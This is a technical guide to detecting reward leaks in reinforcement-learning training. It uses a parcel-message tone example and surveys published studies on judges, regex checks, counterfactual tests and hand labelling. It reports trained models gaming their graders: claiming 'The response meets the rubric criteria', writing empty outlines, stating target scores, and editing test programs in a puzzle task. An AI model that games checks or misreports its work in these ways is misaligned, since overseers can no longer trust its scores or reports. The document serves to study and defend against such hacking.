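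Names can also appear in unexpected places, such as file names. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models build AI agents for a business customer. A language model plays the customer, and the model doing the building isn't supposed to know that. One log file had "usersim" in its name, which would have revealed the simulation, so the researchers share the builder's own log files one at a time instead of the whole folder.

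They also give the builder a reduced task description, made by copying only the fields on an approved list. A program then searches the copy for forbidden markers and stops the run if it finds one. An approved list is safer than a list of things to delete, because any field that somebody forgets stays hidden. A developer can prepare the policy's prompt in the same way. The prompt has to include the warmth setting, but it usually doesn't need the judge's checklist. A policy that has never seen the checklist can only guess at its wording.

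### Sort the forms

A message about a late parcel could state its settings in at least five forms:

| Form | Example | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | "Warmth and formality matter to us in every note." | Pattern, then judge |
| Number with its scale | "Friendliness: 8 out of 10." | Pattern |
| Synonym | "Here's a cheerful, laid-back update on your parcel." | Judge |
| Claim to have met the target | "This note has exactly the tone you asked for." | Judge |
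| Copied prompt format | "Tone settings: warmth 0.8, formality 0.2" | Pattern |

The forms need separate treatment because a check can do well on one and badly on another. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, encountered this problem with models they trained to stop revealing facts about particular people, such as Bruce Lee, while still saying something useful about the wider subject. Their audit makes a distinction that also applies to naming leaks, although their case isn't one, since the facts are not settings and the concern is what a user learns. A judge marks an answer for lexical leakage if it mentions the person's name, an alias, a misspelling or a translation, and for semantic leakage if it reveals information about the person. An answer can have either label, both or neither.

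After a short round of supervised training and before any reinforcement learning, Balbastre and colleagues' smallest model had a median lexical leakage of 49% and a median semantic leakage of 55% across ten people. Some answers must therefore have revealed facts without naming the person, and a search for names would have missed them. In another condition, they gave full reward to any answer that matched no pattern on a list of forbidden terms. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way still revealed facts in a median of 50% of its answers to new questions. Training against the list may explain some of that, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on patterns alone.

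A message can also state one setting and not the other. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, studied partial disclosure by giving one model's written reasoning to weaker models, a tenth at a time, and recording when the reasoning first stated the answer. In their study, the answer leaked to the models reading the reasoning, and no model earned reward for the leak. Some of the problems were logic puzzles whose answer is a grid with many cells. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 40.1% of their first correct answers came before the reasoning had stated the whole grid. On average, 82.8% of the cells had appeared by the time a model first got the puzzle right. A check that waits for a complete statement would miss much of this partial disclosure, so the parcel check should record warmth and formality separately.

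### Write patterns for the exact forms

Patterns take little compute to run and give the same result every time, but carelessly written ones match the wrong text. A search for "warm" also matches "lukewarm" and "swarm", and a search for "0.8" also matches "10.8" and "0.85". Matching only whole words and whole numbers fixes these cases. The pattern would still match the weight of a 0.8 kilogram parcel, so a number should count only when it appears close to a name from the list or in a copied label.

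Researchers disagree about whether exact matching suits short answers. Cheng and colleagues used it for competition maths problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They counted the answer as stated once it appeared as a standalone number anywhere in the reasoning. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, avoided exact matching in a similar setting because a short answer can match unrelated text by chance.

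The objection applies to the competition problems too. If the answer is 12, a 12 may appear in an intermediate step long before the reasoning concludes. Cheng and colleagues found that when the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the match. False early matches would inflate that figure. When models could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the match. This result is safer because false early matches could only have lowered that share. A bare number is too weak a sign of a tone setting, because the same digits also appear in weights and prices.

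The program should put the text into a standard form before matching. Lower-casing it, collapsing spaces and turning "80%", "8/10" and "eight out of ten" into 0.8 lets one pattern replace several. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) used a simple version of this for a different purpose, which was to keep a model's training programs out of its exam so that it wasn't tested on memorized material. The exam dropped any program identical to a training program, either as written or after removing comments and spaces. It still let through programs that used the same template with different values. One exam program contained the same set of tokens as a training program but passed because its text was different.

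To catch copied prompts, a developer can have the program fail any output that repeats 12 consecutive tokens of hidden text, such as the judge's instructions. Matches that long seldom happen by chance, so the rule raises few false alarms. It would catch a policy that recites the checklist but miss most naming leaks, because they are too short. For example, "warmth 0.8" is only about five tokens long, and "avoids jargon" is shorter.

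In outline, the whole check looks like this:

```
function check(message, customer_text, settings):
    text = standard_form(message)
    flags = empty list

    for name in ["warmth", "formality"]:
        for each place where name and a number on its scale
                occur within five words of each other:
            if customer_text does not contain the same phrase:
                add (name, "number with scale") to flags

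    if text contains "tone settings" or "tone rating":
        add "copied format" to flags

    if text repeats 12 tokens in a row from the judge's prompt:
        add "copied instructions" to flags

    if flags is empty:
        for name in ["warmth", "formality"]:
            if leak_judge(message, customer_text, name, settings) is "yes":
                add (name, "judge") to flags

    return flags
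```

The check compares each message with the customer's text so that it doesn't flag a reply to a customer whose lamp has a warmth dial at 0.8. The patterns flag only forms that rarely occur in honest messages, and everything else goes to the judge. If running the judge on every message costs too much, a broad list of words such as "warm", "friendly" and "casual" can select which messages it reads, but the check will then miss any synonym that isn't on the list.

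### Add a judge for the rest

Labiad and colleagues needed a judge because the small model they trained could have earned reward by solving a maths problem and putting the answer in a hint. It wrote up to ten hints for each problem, a larger model used them to attempt the problem, and the small model's reward depended on how often those attempts succeeded. Putting the answer in a hint is the closest to a naming leak of the leaks described here, because the small model would earn reward by telling the larger one something it was supposed to work out. But the answer is not a control variable, and the small model's prompt didn't contain it.

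Their leak judge receives the correct answer and one hint. Its prompt tells it not to solve the problem itself and to reply with only "yes" or "no". "Yes" means the hint states the answer or a mathematically equivalent value, and "no" means the hint offers only methods, strategies or part of a setup.

Cheng and colleagues used a judge for the logic puzzles and for multiple-choice questions, where reasoning can express the answer in many ways. In their prompt, they also instruct the judge not to solve the task, not to count hints or a narrowing of the options, and not to piece an answer together from separate passages.

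The instruction not to solve the problem has a counterpart in the parcel example. A judge that knows the target is 0.8 and reads a very friendly message might reason that the message reveals its setting. In a sense it does, but that is what the company wanted. The prompt therefore has to separate having a tone from describing it:

```
You will see a tone setting, a customer's message and our reply.
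Answer "yes" if the reply tells the reader what its own tone is, or
what tone someone asked for, in words or numbers.
Answer "no" if the reply simply has that tone, or if it uses a word
such as "warm" about something else.
Answer "no" if the customer asked about the tone.
Do not rate the tone yourself. Reply only "yes" or "no".
```

Examples help most when they lie close to the boundary:

| Text in the reply | Correct answer | Reason |
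|---|---|---|
| "Here's a cheerful, laid-back update on your parcel." | Yes | It describes its own tone |
| "We kept this one relaxed, as instructed." | Yes | It claims to have followed the setting |
| "So sorry, Maria, your parcel is running late!" | No | It is friendly without saying so |
| "Warm wishes from all of us" | No | It is an ordinary sign-off |
| "Your lamp's warmth dial goes up to 1." | No | It describes the lamp |

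Some texts are hard to classify. "Just a friendly reminder" describes its own tone, but people write it every day. Whoever builds the check has to decide how to classify such phrases and put the rule in the judge's prompt, or the judge will decide differently from one message to the next.

Each question should cover one thing. In the audit by Balbastre and colleagues, a single label covers both refusing to answer and steering away from the topic. Under their best reward, a three-billion-parameter model received the label for useful discussion of the wider subject in a median of 98.3% of answers, and that combined label in 82.5%. The researchers wanted the model to steer away from the person, among other things, so they had to warn readers not to take the second figure as a sign of failure. A parcel judge that combined synonyms with claims of success would cause similar confusion, so it would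 be better to ask about them separately once the check is in regular use.

A narrow definition also seems to make a judge more reliable, because it is easier to decide whether a text explicitly states something than what the text is mainly doing. Cheng and colleagues' leak judge agreed with their own reading of all 50 examples they checked from each of the two judged datasets. When the same model judged whether a passage mainly set up an approach or mainly carried out a derivation, it agreed with them in only 42 of 50 cases.

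### What an over-sensitive scan finds

A developer could flag every word on the list and have a person review the matches. Srivastava and colleagues used this approach to find evaluation material that their agent-building models should not see. Their program searches everything visible to the model, including files, the record of model calls and the event log. It looks for three classes of marker: privileged files, pointers to evaluation data and leaked context. They tuned it to flag too much rather than too little, and a person then read each match in context.

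Across seven tasks, the scan produced 348 hits, and none was a real leak. One marker that triggered it was the phrase "ground truth". The models in this benchmark write test cases for the agents they build as part of their normal work, and "ground truth" is the usual term for the expected answers. The phrase was still reasonable to search for, because a stray answer key might well carry that label.

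Letting the scan over-trigger makes sense when a person can read every hit, and 348 hits are few enough to read. But the result is little evidence of whether the scan would find a real leak, because the tasks may not have contained any. Planting a few fake answer keys in them would have tested this.

The word "warm" would cause more trouble in the parcel example. People write "warm wishes" and "a warm welcome", and a message about a coat might call it warm. If 5% of honest messages included the word, a scan of 10,000 honest messages would raise about 500 false alarms. These would cluster in requests for high warmth, where phrases like "warm wishes" are more common. An auditor who saw flags increase with the warmth setting might conclude that the model was leaking the setting, when it was only writing warmly as requested. The noun "warmth" is rarer in letters to customers, and "warmth" next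 to a number is much rarer.

### Label a sample by hand

Comparing the check's verdicts with hand labels gives its recall, the share of leaks it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean texts it flags. Labellers should work without seeing the check's verdicts. At first, two people should label the same texts separately, since their disagreements show where the definition is vague.

A random sample of outputs is a poor way to measure recall. If 1% of messages leak, 500 random messages contain about five leaks, and a check that catches only 55% of leaks would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. A better test uses leaks written on purpose, say 50 in each of the five forms, placed at different points in ordinary messages. If the check catches all 50 of one form, its recall for that form is very probably above 94%. If it catches 47, the best estimate is 94%, with a plausible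 range from about 84% to 98%.

The developer should measure recall separately for each form of leak. Suppose the check catches all 200 planted leaks in four of the forms but only 38 of the 50 synonyms. Its overall recall is 238 out of 250, or 95%, but its recall for synonyms is 76%. If the policy leaks only through synonyms, the relevant figure is 76%. Planted leaks may also be more obvious than the ones a policy produces, so the developer should add every real leak they find to the test set. A policy that loses reward for flagged text may start to reword its leaks, and the old recall figures will then no longer apply.

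Estimating the false-positive rate takes a larger sample because the rate is usually small. If the check flags 10 of 500 clean messages, the estimate is 2%, with a plausible range from about 1.1% to 3.6%. The clean messages should include harmless mentions, such as replies to customers who asked about tone, in roughly their usual proportion. The developer should also record which pattern or question raised each false alarm, since one bad pattern often causes most of them.

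The researchers behind the published checks tested them to very different degrees:

| Check | What it looks for | Method | Test of its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An answer stated in written reasoning | Exact match for whole numbers, judge otherwise | Judge agreed with people in 100 of 100 cases; no test of the exact match |
| Labiad and colleagues | An answer stated in a hint | Yes-or-no judge | None reported |
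| Balbastre and colleagues | A person's name or facts about the person | Judge with separate labels | None reported |
| Schröder | Training programs repeated in an exam | Exact match, with and without comments and spaces | Comparison with a looser measure of similarity |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Evaluation material visible to the model | Broad string search | A person read all 348 hits; no test of recall |

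Even with the perfect agreement in the first row, the true rate could be as low as about 94%, because each dataset has only 50 cases. Agreement also counts false alarms and missed leaks together, so it doesn't show how many leaks the judge would miss.

The lack of a test matters less for Labiad and colleagues' main conclusion than for their estimate of how often hints leak. Their judge flagged 0.44% of hints, and 3% of problems had at least one flagged hint. The trained hint writer raised the share of hard problems that the larger model solved within 128 attempts from 19.0% to 39.2%. Leaks in 3% of problems can't account for a gain of about 20 percentage points, unless the judge missed most leaks. But the 0.44% is uncertain, because a judge that wrongly flagged 0.44% of clean hints would give the same figure if no hint leaked.

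### How many flags are real

Because leaks are usually rare, a check with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the policy writes 10,000 messages and 1% of them leak. A check with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate gives:

- real leaks flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95
- clean messages flagged = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- precision = 95 / (95 + 198) = 32%

Precision is the share of flags that are real leaks, so about two flags in three would be false. It depends heavily on how common leaks are:

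| Share of messages that leak | Real leaks flagged | Clean messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9 or 10 | 200 | 5% |

When leaks are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching the last few leaks. At a leak rate of 1%, catching every leak would raise precision only from 32% to 34%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 49%. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate matters just as much, because precision would fall from 47% to 21% as the true rate rose from 1.1% to 3.6%.

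Having a second reader check the flagged messages helps more than either change. Suppose this reader, human or machine, keeps 95% of the real leaks and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. About 90 real leaks and 20 false alarms remain, for a precision of 82%. This only works if the second reader makes different mistakes from the first. Running the same judge again with the same prompt would mostly repeat the false alarms.

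The raw share of flagged messages is also misleading. In this example the check flags 2.93% of messages, nearly three times the true leak rate. If the developer knows both error rates, a correction recovers the true figure:

leak rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 1%. On a training chart, the start of this leak would look like a rise from 2.0% to 2.9%. Running the check on the untrained model first gives a baseline for spotting such a rise. The baseline can drift, though, because a policy that learns to write warmer messages will also write more warm wishes.

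### How many outputs to read

A program can check every output, but people can read only a sample, and a small sample can easily contain no leaks. The speaker in the picture experiment that wrote coordinates most often did so in 0.78% of its phrases. The chance that a random sample of *n* phrases contains none is (1 − 0.0078)^*n*:

| Outputs read | Chance of missing the leak entirely |
|---|---|
| 100 | 46% |
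| 300 | 10% |
| 383 | 5% |
| 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% |

An auditor who reads 100 phrases and finds them all clean learns very little. As a rule of thumb, the number of outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak is about 3 divided by the leak rate, or 300 outputs for a leak rate of 1%. This assumes that the reader recognizes every leak. If the reader recognizes 95% of them, the 383 in the table rises to 403.

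The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent, but several answers to the same prompt are not. In Labiad and colleagues' data, which had about ten hints per problem, 3% of problems had at least one flagged hint. If flagged hints had fallen at random, the figure would have been around 4%, which suggests that they tended to occur in the same problems. Sampling one message from each of 100 requests is therefore more informative than sampling eight from each of 12 requests.

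Reading more replies where leaks are likely also helps, such as replies to hard requests for a message both very warm and very formal. Suppose these make up 5% of requests and the policy leaks in 10% of its replies to them and nowhere else. The overall leak rate is then 0.5%, and an auditor who read 100 replies drawn at random from all requests would miss the leak 61% of the time. Drawing all 100 from the hard requests would reduce that chance to about 0.003%.

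## Testing whether the score depends on the naming

A text check can't show whether naming a setting raised the score. A developer can test this by altering the scorer's input and seeing whether the score changes. These tests use saved outputs, so they don't interfere with training.

Suppose the text check flags this reply, which the policy wrote for a target of warmth 0.8 and formality 0.2:

> Hi Maria! Your parcel will now arrive on Friday. So sorry about the wait, and here's your update with warmth 0.8 and formality 0.2.

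The table gives invented scores for this message and for several altered inputs. The reward is again 1 minus the average distance of the two ratings from their targets.

| What the judge reads | Warmth | Formality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full message | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| The message ending at "So sorry about the wait" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The message without its last sentence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
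| The full message, with "warmth 0.2" instead of "warmth 0.8" | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Maria's letter and no reply | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Maria's letter, the tone settings and no reply | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

### Remove the statement

The most direct test follows from the definition of a naming leak. Score the text *y*, take out the statement to get *y′*, and score again:

gain = *S(y)* − *S(y′)*

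Cutting only the words about the update and its settings lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.80, so those words account for a gain of 0.18. One message is weak evidence, because a judge's ratings vary. If gains typically differ by about 0.15 from one message to the next, the average over 100 flagged messages is accurate to about ±0.03, and an average gain of 0.18 would be clear evidence of a leak.

The edit must remove only the statement of the settings. Deleting the whole last sentence also removes the apology, and the gain then appears to be 0.28. A judge that ignored the settings might give the full message 0.80 and the version without an apology 0.70, so the statement would seem to add 0.10 even though it had no effect. If the target had been a cold message, removing the apology could have raised the score and hidden a real leak. A developer can measure this side effect by deleting similar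 amounts of harmless text from messages that don't state their settings.

Synonyms are harder to cut because removing "cheerful, laid-back" may mean rewording a sentence, and a language model that rewords it may also fix typos or make the message more formal. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *RATE* when measuring how much reward models, which are trained to score text, respond to attributes such as sentiment. They had a language model reverse the sentiment of each text and then reverse it back. The final texts had a different distribution of rewards from the originals, so the rewriting had changed more than the sentiment.

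Their solution is to compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. For a naming leak, that means

gain = *S*(statement removed, then put back) − *S*(statement removed)

Suppose the judge ignores the statement, but the rewriter makes the message more formal, which lowers its reward from 0.80 to 0.75. Comparing the original with the rewrite gives a false gain of 0.05. The two rewritten versions both score 0.75, so comparing them correctly gives a gain of zero.

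Reber and colleagues prove that this method is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. The second assumption could easily fail for naming leaks. A judge that copies the stated numbers would give 0.98 to the version with the statement put back, however formal the rest had become. The gain would then be 0.98 − 0.75 = 0.23 instead of 0.18, which still reveals the leak but overstates it.

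### Change the stated value

Changing "warmth 0.8" to "warmth 0.2" leaves the apology, the grammar and the length alone, so it avoids most of the trouble with removal. The target stays at 0.8. The test measures how far the judge's rating follows the number in the text:

following = (rating when the text states 0.8 − rating when it states 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2)

For Maria's message this is (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.80. A result near 0 means the stated value makes no difference, and a result near 1 means the judge more or less copies it. If the scorer guesses a code, the equivalent test is to change "code 5" to "code 2" and see whether the scorer's probability moves to code 2.

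The formula uses the judge's rating because the effect may not show up in the reward. If the target were 0.5, a judge that copied the number would be 0.3 away from it in both cases, so the reward would not change.

A judge might also mark the message down because "warmth 0.2" reads oddly in a friendly note. Changing an unrelated number, such as a parcel's weight, from 0.8 to 0.2 is a partial control, and should leave the tone ratings the same. The swap works poorly on words, since replacing "cheerful" with "frosty" changes the message's tone as well as its description of itself. The swap can also miss a judge that rewards any claim to have followed the settings, whatever the number, which the removal test would catch.

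### Score the prompt without the message

If the judge receives the prompt material but no message from the policy, the score should sit at its floor:

excess = *S*(prompt material, no message) − floor

The floor is usually zero with a rubric, but with a reward based on distance it is whatever an uninformed guess earns. In the example, a judge that reads only Maria's letter rates both tones 0.50, which gives a reward of 0.70. Adding the tone settings to what the judge reads raises the reward to 0.95, which is 0.25 above the floor, even though the judge has no reply to rate.

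That result would mean that the judge treats the settings as evidence of tone, which would be a serious problem if the training code passed them to the judge by mistake. Every message for the same prompt would then receive much the same credit. GRPO subtracts most of this shared credit when it compares messages within a group, but the judge would distinguish poorly between warm and cold messages. This isn't a naming leak, because the policy has written nothing. A developer can test for something closer to a naming leak by submitting "warmth 0.8 and formality 0.2" as the entire message.

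A judge can pass this test for the wrong reason. If it is given no message, it may reply that there is nothing to rate, and some scoring programs turn any reply they can't parse into a zero. The developer should read a few of the judge's replies before accepting a low score as a pass.

### Score with a blind judge

The training judge in the example doesn't see the target, but its prompt asks about "warmth" and "formality", the same words that appear in the message. A blind judge sees neither the target nor those names. It could answer plainer questions, such as whether the writer sounds like a friend of the customer, and the developer could use hand-rated messages to convert its answers to the two scales. The test compares the two judges on the text with and without the statement:

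excess = [*S*train(*y*) − *S*blind(*y*)] − [*S*train(*y′*) − *S*blind(*y′*)]

Suppose the blind judge's ratings earn 0.78 for Maria's full message and 0.79 for the cleanly cut version. The excess is (0.98 − 0.78) − (0.80 − 0.79) = 0.19. Subtracting the second bracket removes any constant difference in strictness between the judges. If nobody can cut the statement cleanly, the average difference between the judges on unflagged messages for similar targets can replace the second bracket.

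The blind judge still reads the statement in the message. If it also gives a higher warmth score to a message that describes itself as warm, the excess shrinks and the leak is harder to see. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of safety. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) found that a rubric can produce close agreement among judges and still be easy to exploit.

Another kind of blinding hides a text's score and origin from a second judge. In one experiment, a model wrote an answer for each criterion in a rubric, designed to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. A judge scored the answer, and a separate verifier then examined the high scorers without knowing the score or how the attacker had worked. In total, 46.4% of attempts both scored highly and failed verification, and editing the rubrics reduced this to 36.0%. These were deliberate attacks, so the figures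 don't predict how often a policy would find such answers in training. But the blinding is easy to copy, and it stops the verifier from simply deferring to the judge.

### Leakage tests in an auditing system

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) describes a set of tests that includes versions of removal and prompt-only scoring. An auditor model talks to a target model and tries to draw out a behaviour such as flattery or blackmail, and a judge scores the target's replies. A probe, a linear formula applied to the target's internal activations, learns to predict the scores the conversation will reach.

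The prompts in this system contain the name of the behaviour, labels for the starting scenario and the auditor's instructions. If the judge sees them, it may give a high score because the conversation is about blackmail, when the target never attempted any. Nobody trains the target to earn these scores, so this only resembles a naming leak. The tests still carry over:

| Test | What changes | What counts as failure |
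|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Behaviour names, scenario labels and auditor instructions disappear or become neutral placeholders | The judge's new scores differ greatly from the old ones |
| Metadata only | All the target's replies disappear, leaving the system prompt and scenario | The judge's scores rise above the floor |
| New scenarios | The probe trains on some scenarios and faces others | Not stated, but a sharp drop in accuracy would suggest reliance on the scenarios |
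| Prompt only, for the probe | The probe trains on activations from before the target's first reply | It predicts the judge's verdict clearly better than chance |
| Shuffled labels | The behaviour labels move at random between scenarios | The probe still scores well |

Jao and Lampinen write that they apply these tests before trusting an experiment's scores, but they report no results from any of them. They also do not say how much disagreement would count as failing the redaction test. The tests are therefore a recommended procedure, with no evidence yet of how often they find a problem.

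The redaction test also needs care in their system because the judge's prompt names the behaviour under audit. Taking the name out of that prompt could change the scores simply because it removes the judge's instruction about what to look for. For the same reason, a developer in the parcel example should redact the message and either leave the judge's questions unchanged or replace them with ones that measure the same thing.

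Earlier work on the project reported a related shortcut in probes trained to distinguish conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that didn't. When a separate model had written the matched replies, the probes scored 0.94 on new pairs made the same way but averaged 0.51 on pairs made in other ways, where 0.5 is chance. The probes had apparently learned the other model's writing style. A developer who trains a leak detector on messages with and without an inserted statement runs the same risk, and should test it on leaks that somebody else wrote.

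### Regrade the answers

Editing works when the statement is in a single phrase. If claims appear throughout an answer, it is easier to change the judge's instructions and rescore the unedited text.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with a Qwen model they had trained on science questions. The model first imitated answers from a larger model that had the judge's rubric and was told to maximize the score. They then trained it with GRPO, using rewards from a judge that marked each rubric item as met or not. The trained model never saw the rubric in its prompt.

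By step 600, the model was praising its own work in many of its answers. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it said the derivation was there, described the argument as factual and the sections as clearly labelled, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." This answer received full marks, while one from a differently trained model that wrote out actual formulas got 0.648. When such a claim repeats a rubric item, it states a scoring variable, though a general claim to be correct only resembles a naming leak. The claims that repeat rubric items make this the closest published evidence of such a leak on a large scale.

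The researchers used keyword and phrase matching to flag 3,082 (75.2%) of 4,096 answers from step 600. The same judge regraded the flagged answers under a new prompt, which told it to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone and to provide a supporting quotation for every content item it marked as met. The researchers then withdrew credit wherever the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Unflagged answers kept their scores.

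| Stage | Mean score of all 4,096 answers | Share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.8297 | – |
| Regrading by the judge | 0.4224 | 96% |
| Check of the quotations | 0.4040 | 4% |

The flagged answers' scores fell by about 0.57 on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the new prompt, so the judge could recognize empty claims once its instructions mentioned them. The original scores were also no longer much use for training, because all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of groups, which gave GRPO no score differences to learn from.

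The new prompt changed two things at once, though, by excluding claims and demanding evidence. A stricter judge might also have lowered the scores of honest answers, and regrading a sample of unflagged ones would have shown how many. The comparison with another training method doesn't settle this, because the search had flagged only 1.7% of that method's answers. In that method, the model learned from the larger model's token probabilities on its own attempts instead of copying finished answers. Regrading lowered its mean only from 0.894 to 0.889, but that overall drop means the few flagged answers lost roughly 0.3 each. The mean stayed stable mainly because the flagged phrases were rare.

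Regrading also exposed a trick that involved no claims. In a second run, the larger model's instructions didn't mention maximizing a score. The trained model learned to write outlines with directions to the reader such as "Provide a quantitative example", and the judge accepted them as answers. Regrading the flagged outlines lowered their mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. A low regrade therefore shows that the judge gave credit for missing content, but the developer has to read the answers to see whether naming contributed.

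### Watch the gap between two judges

A leak may begin hundreds of steps into a run. To catch it, a developer can track two scores throughout training. The *proxy score* is the one training uses. The *gold score* comes from a more trusted judge, such as the blind judge from the parcel example, and serves only as a check.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The gold judge cost at least 20 times as much per token, so it was too expensive to grade every training output but affordable at intervals.

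In the medical run with the largest model, the gold and proxy scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The warning sign is one judge's curve rising while the other's falls. Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap between the curves, because one judge may be more generous. A constant bias like that moves a judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't make the curves move in opposite directions. This reasoning fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy's writing changes, for example if that judge marks a new style down too much. Yang and colleagues also compared the judges item by item at step 600 of the medical run. The proxy judge gave credit and the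 gold judge refused it on 41.5% of all items, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%. The researchers ran nearly every setup only once, so the exact steps and sizes could differ in another run.

Divergence alone isn't enough to identify the cause. In these runs, late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, with no sign that naming was responsible. A developer who suspects a naming leak should calculate the gap separately for messages that the text check flags and those it doesn't. If naming is the cause, the gap should be much wider among flagged messages and grow as those messages become more common.

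### Search the training log

A developer who saved the outputs but never ran a gold judge can still look for the point in training when the model began to rely on a trick. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in the judges of the CHERRL environment, built an agent to do this. The agent receives each output with its prompt, training step, rubric and total score, but not the separate quality score or the bonus for the planted feature.

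The agent can open outputs from any step, test for common tricks, run its own Python analyses and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful searches, it first sampled the whole run and found a suspicious pattern. It then measured how common the pattern was at different steps to narrow down when it increased. Its report gives an onset step and the evidence for it.

The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and with simple monitors that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows how many steps too late (+) or too early (−) each detector placed the onset in the runs with planted self-praise and favoured words:

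| Detector | Self-praise, instructions | Favoured words, instructions | Self-praise, health | Favoured words, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | +4 | +16 | −6 | −5 |
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | +11 | +41 | −1 | −15 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | +12 | +104 | +14 | +5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | −15 | +102 | −14 | +2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | −8 | +35 | −10 | +19 |
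| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | +12 | +34 | −302 | +9 |
| Simple monitor | −146 | +53 | No alert | No alert |
| Simple monitor with scores | −188 | +74 | No alert | No alert |

The first and third rows use the same model, so the agent's tools and procedure seem to account for much of its advantage. Across all six runs with hacking, its errors totalled 120 steps, against 198 for Claude Code with that model. For favoured words on the instruction tasks, the onset could fall anywhere from step 115 to step 161 depending on the thresholds, so the differences between the four detectors that gave an onset within that range mean little. The agent cost about five cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

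Every run in the evaluation included hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent can also identify when the hacking began but get the cause wrong. With the larger Qwen model on the health tasks, it placed the onset of self-praise to within one step but described the trick as a formatting template. Someone trying to fix a naming leak would need a correct description of the trick as much as the time it began.

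Comparing only the first and last steps of a run is a poor way to find when a trick began. In an exploratory trial with another model, the agent did that and reported step 631, when the trick was most obvious, but it had emerged around step 116. For a leak with known names, a person can locate the onset without an agent by running the text check on every 50th step, finding where the share of flagged messages begins to climb, and reading outputs from just before and after the rise.

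## What to do with a flagged output during training

When a check flags a message, the safest response is to change the training setup so that naming a setting earns no reward, because errors in the check then do less harm. If naming a setting can still earn reward, penalizing flagged messages discourages it only when the check catches enough cases, and dropping flagged messages from training doesn't discourage it at all.

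| Choice | Effect on a flagged message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause | Naming the setting gained it little or nothing | Synonyms may still earn credit |
| Drop it | It has no effect on training | Missed leaks keep their full reward |
| Subtract a penalty | It loses a fixed amount | Wrongly flagged messages lose it too |
| Set its reward to zero | It loses everything it earned | Weak where honest messages score low |
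| Withhold the main reward | Its whole group earns reward only for avoiding leaks | One false alarm affects the whole group |
| Confine what it teaches | It changes only parameters that the developer later removes | Useful learning can disappear with them |

### Remove the reward for naming

In the parcel example, a program could cut "warmth 0.8" from the message before the judge reads it. Chang and colleagues did something similar when they stripped out remarks about the request before computing their metrics. An honest message flagged by mistake then loses a phrase but keeps its reward. However, the reward no longer discourages the policy from writing the phrase, so the program has to keep cutting it after release.

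The developer can also train with a blind judge like the one described earlier, whose prompt leaves out the control variables' names. Copying "warmth 0.8" into the output is then less likely to affect the judge's score, although "a friendly update" still might.

Another option is to replace the settings in the policy's prompt with meaningless codes, such as "K7" for warmth 0.8. A judge that has never seen the list of codes learns nothing about tone from a copied "K7", and an odd string is easy to search for. But the policy has to learn what each code means from rewards alone, and once it has, it can still name the tone in ordinary words, as in "a friendly update". Codes also don't help when the scorer's task is to guess the code, as in training for distinct strategies, so a program has to delete the code from the text before scoring.

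The simplest change is to tell the policy not to name the trait. *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) gives a model 16 personality and communication traits to express in dialogue or emails. The dialogue prompt asks for concrete behaviour and forbids naming or explaining traits and scores. A second prompt, for rewriting the draft, asks the model to let readers infer the pattern. The wording is useful, but the researchers trained no model with these prompts and didn't measure the instruction's effect.

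Instructions not to hack can also do damage. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles and let them edit the program that tests the answers. Telling a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model not to tamper with the tests reduced hacking faster than penalties did. But the stricter of the two prompts reduced the share of puzzles the model really solved to zero, and the milder one left it near 40%.

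Removing cheating from the examples that the model imitates before reinforcement learning worked better. About 1.2% of Khalifa and colleagues' examples contained cheating. After imitating the full set and then going through reinforcement learning, the Qwen model cheated in 96% of its final test answers. When the researchers removed the cheating examples first, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any method they tried. Someone preparing example messages for the parcel policy should likewise find and remove those that state settings.

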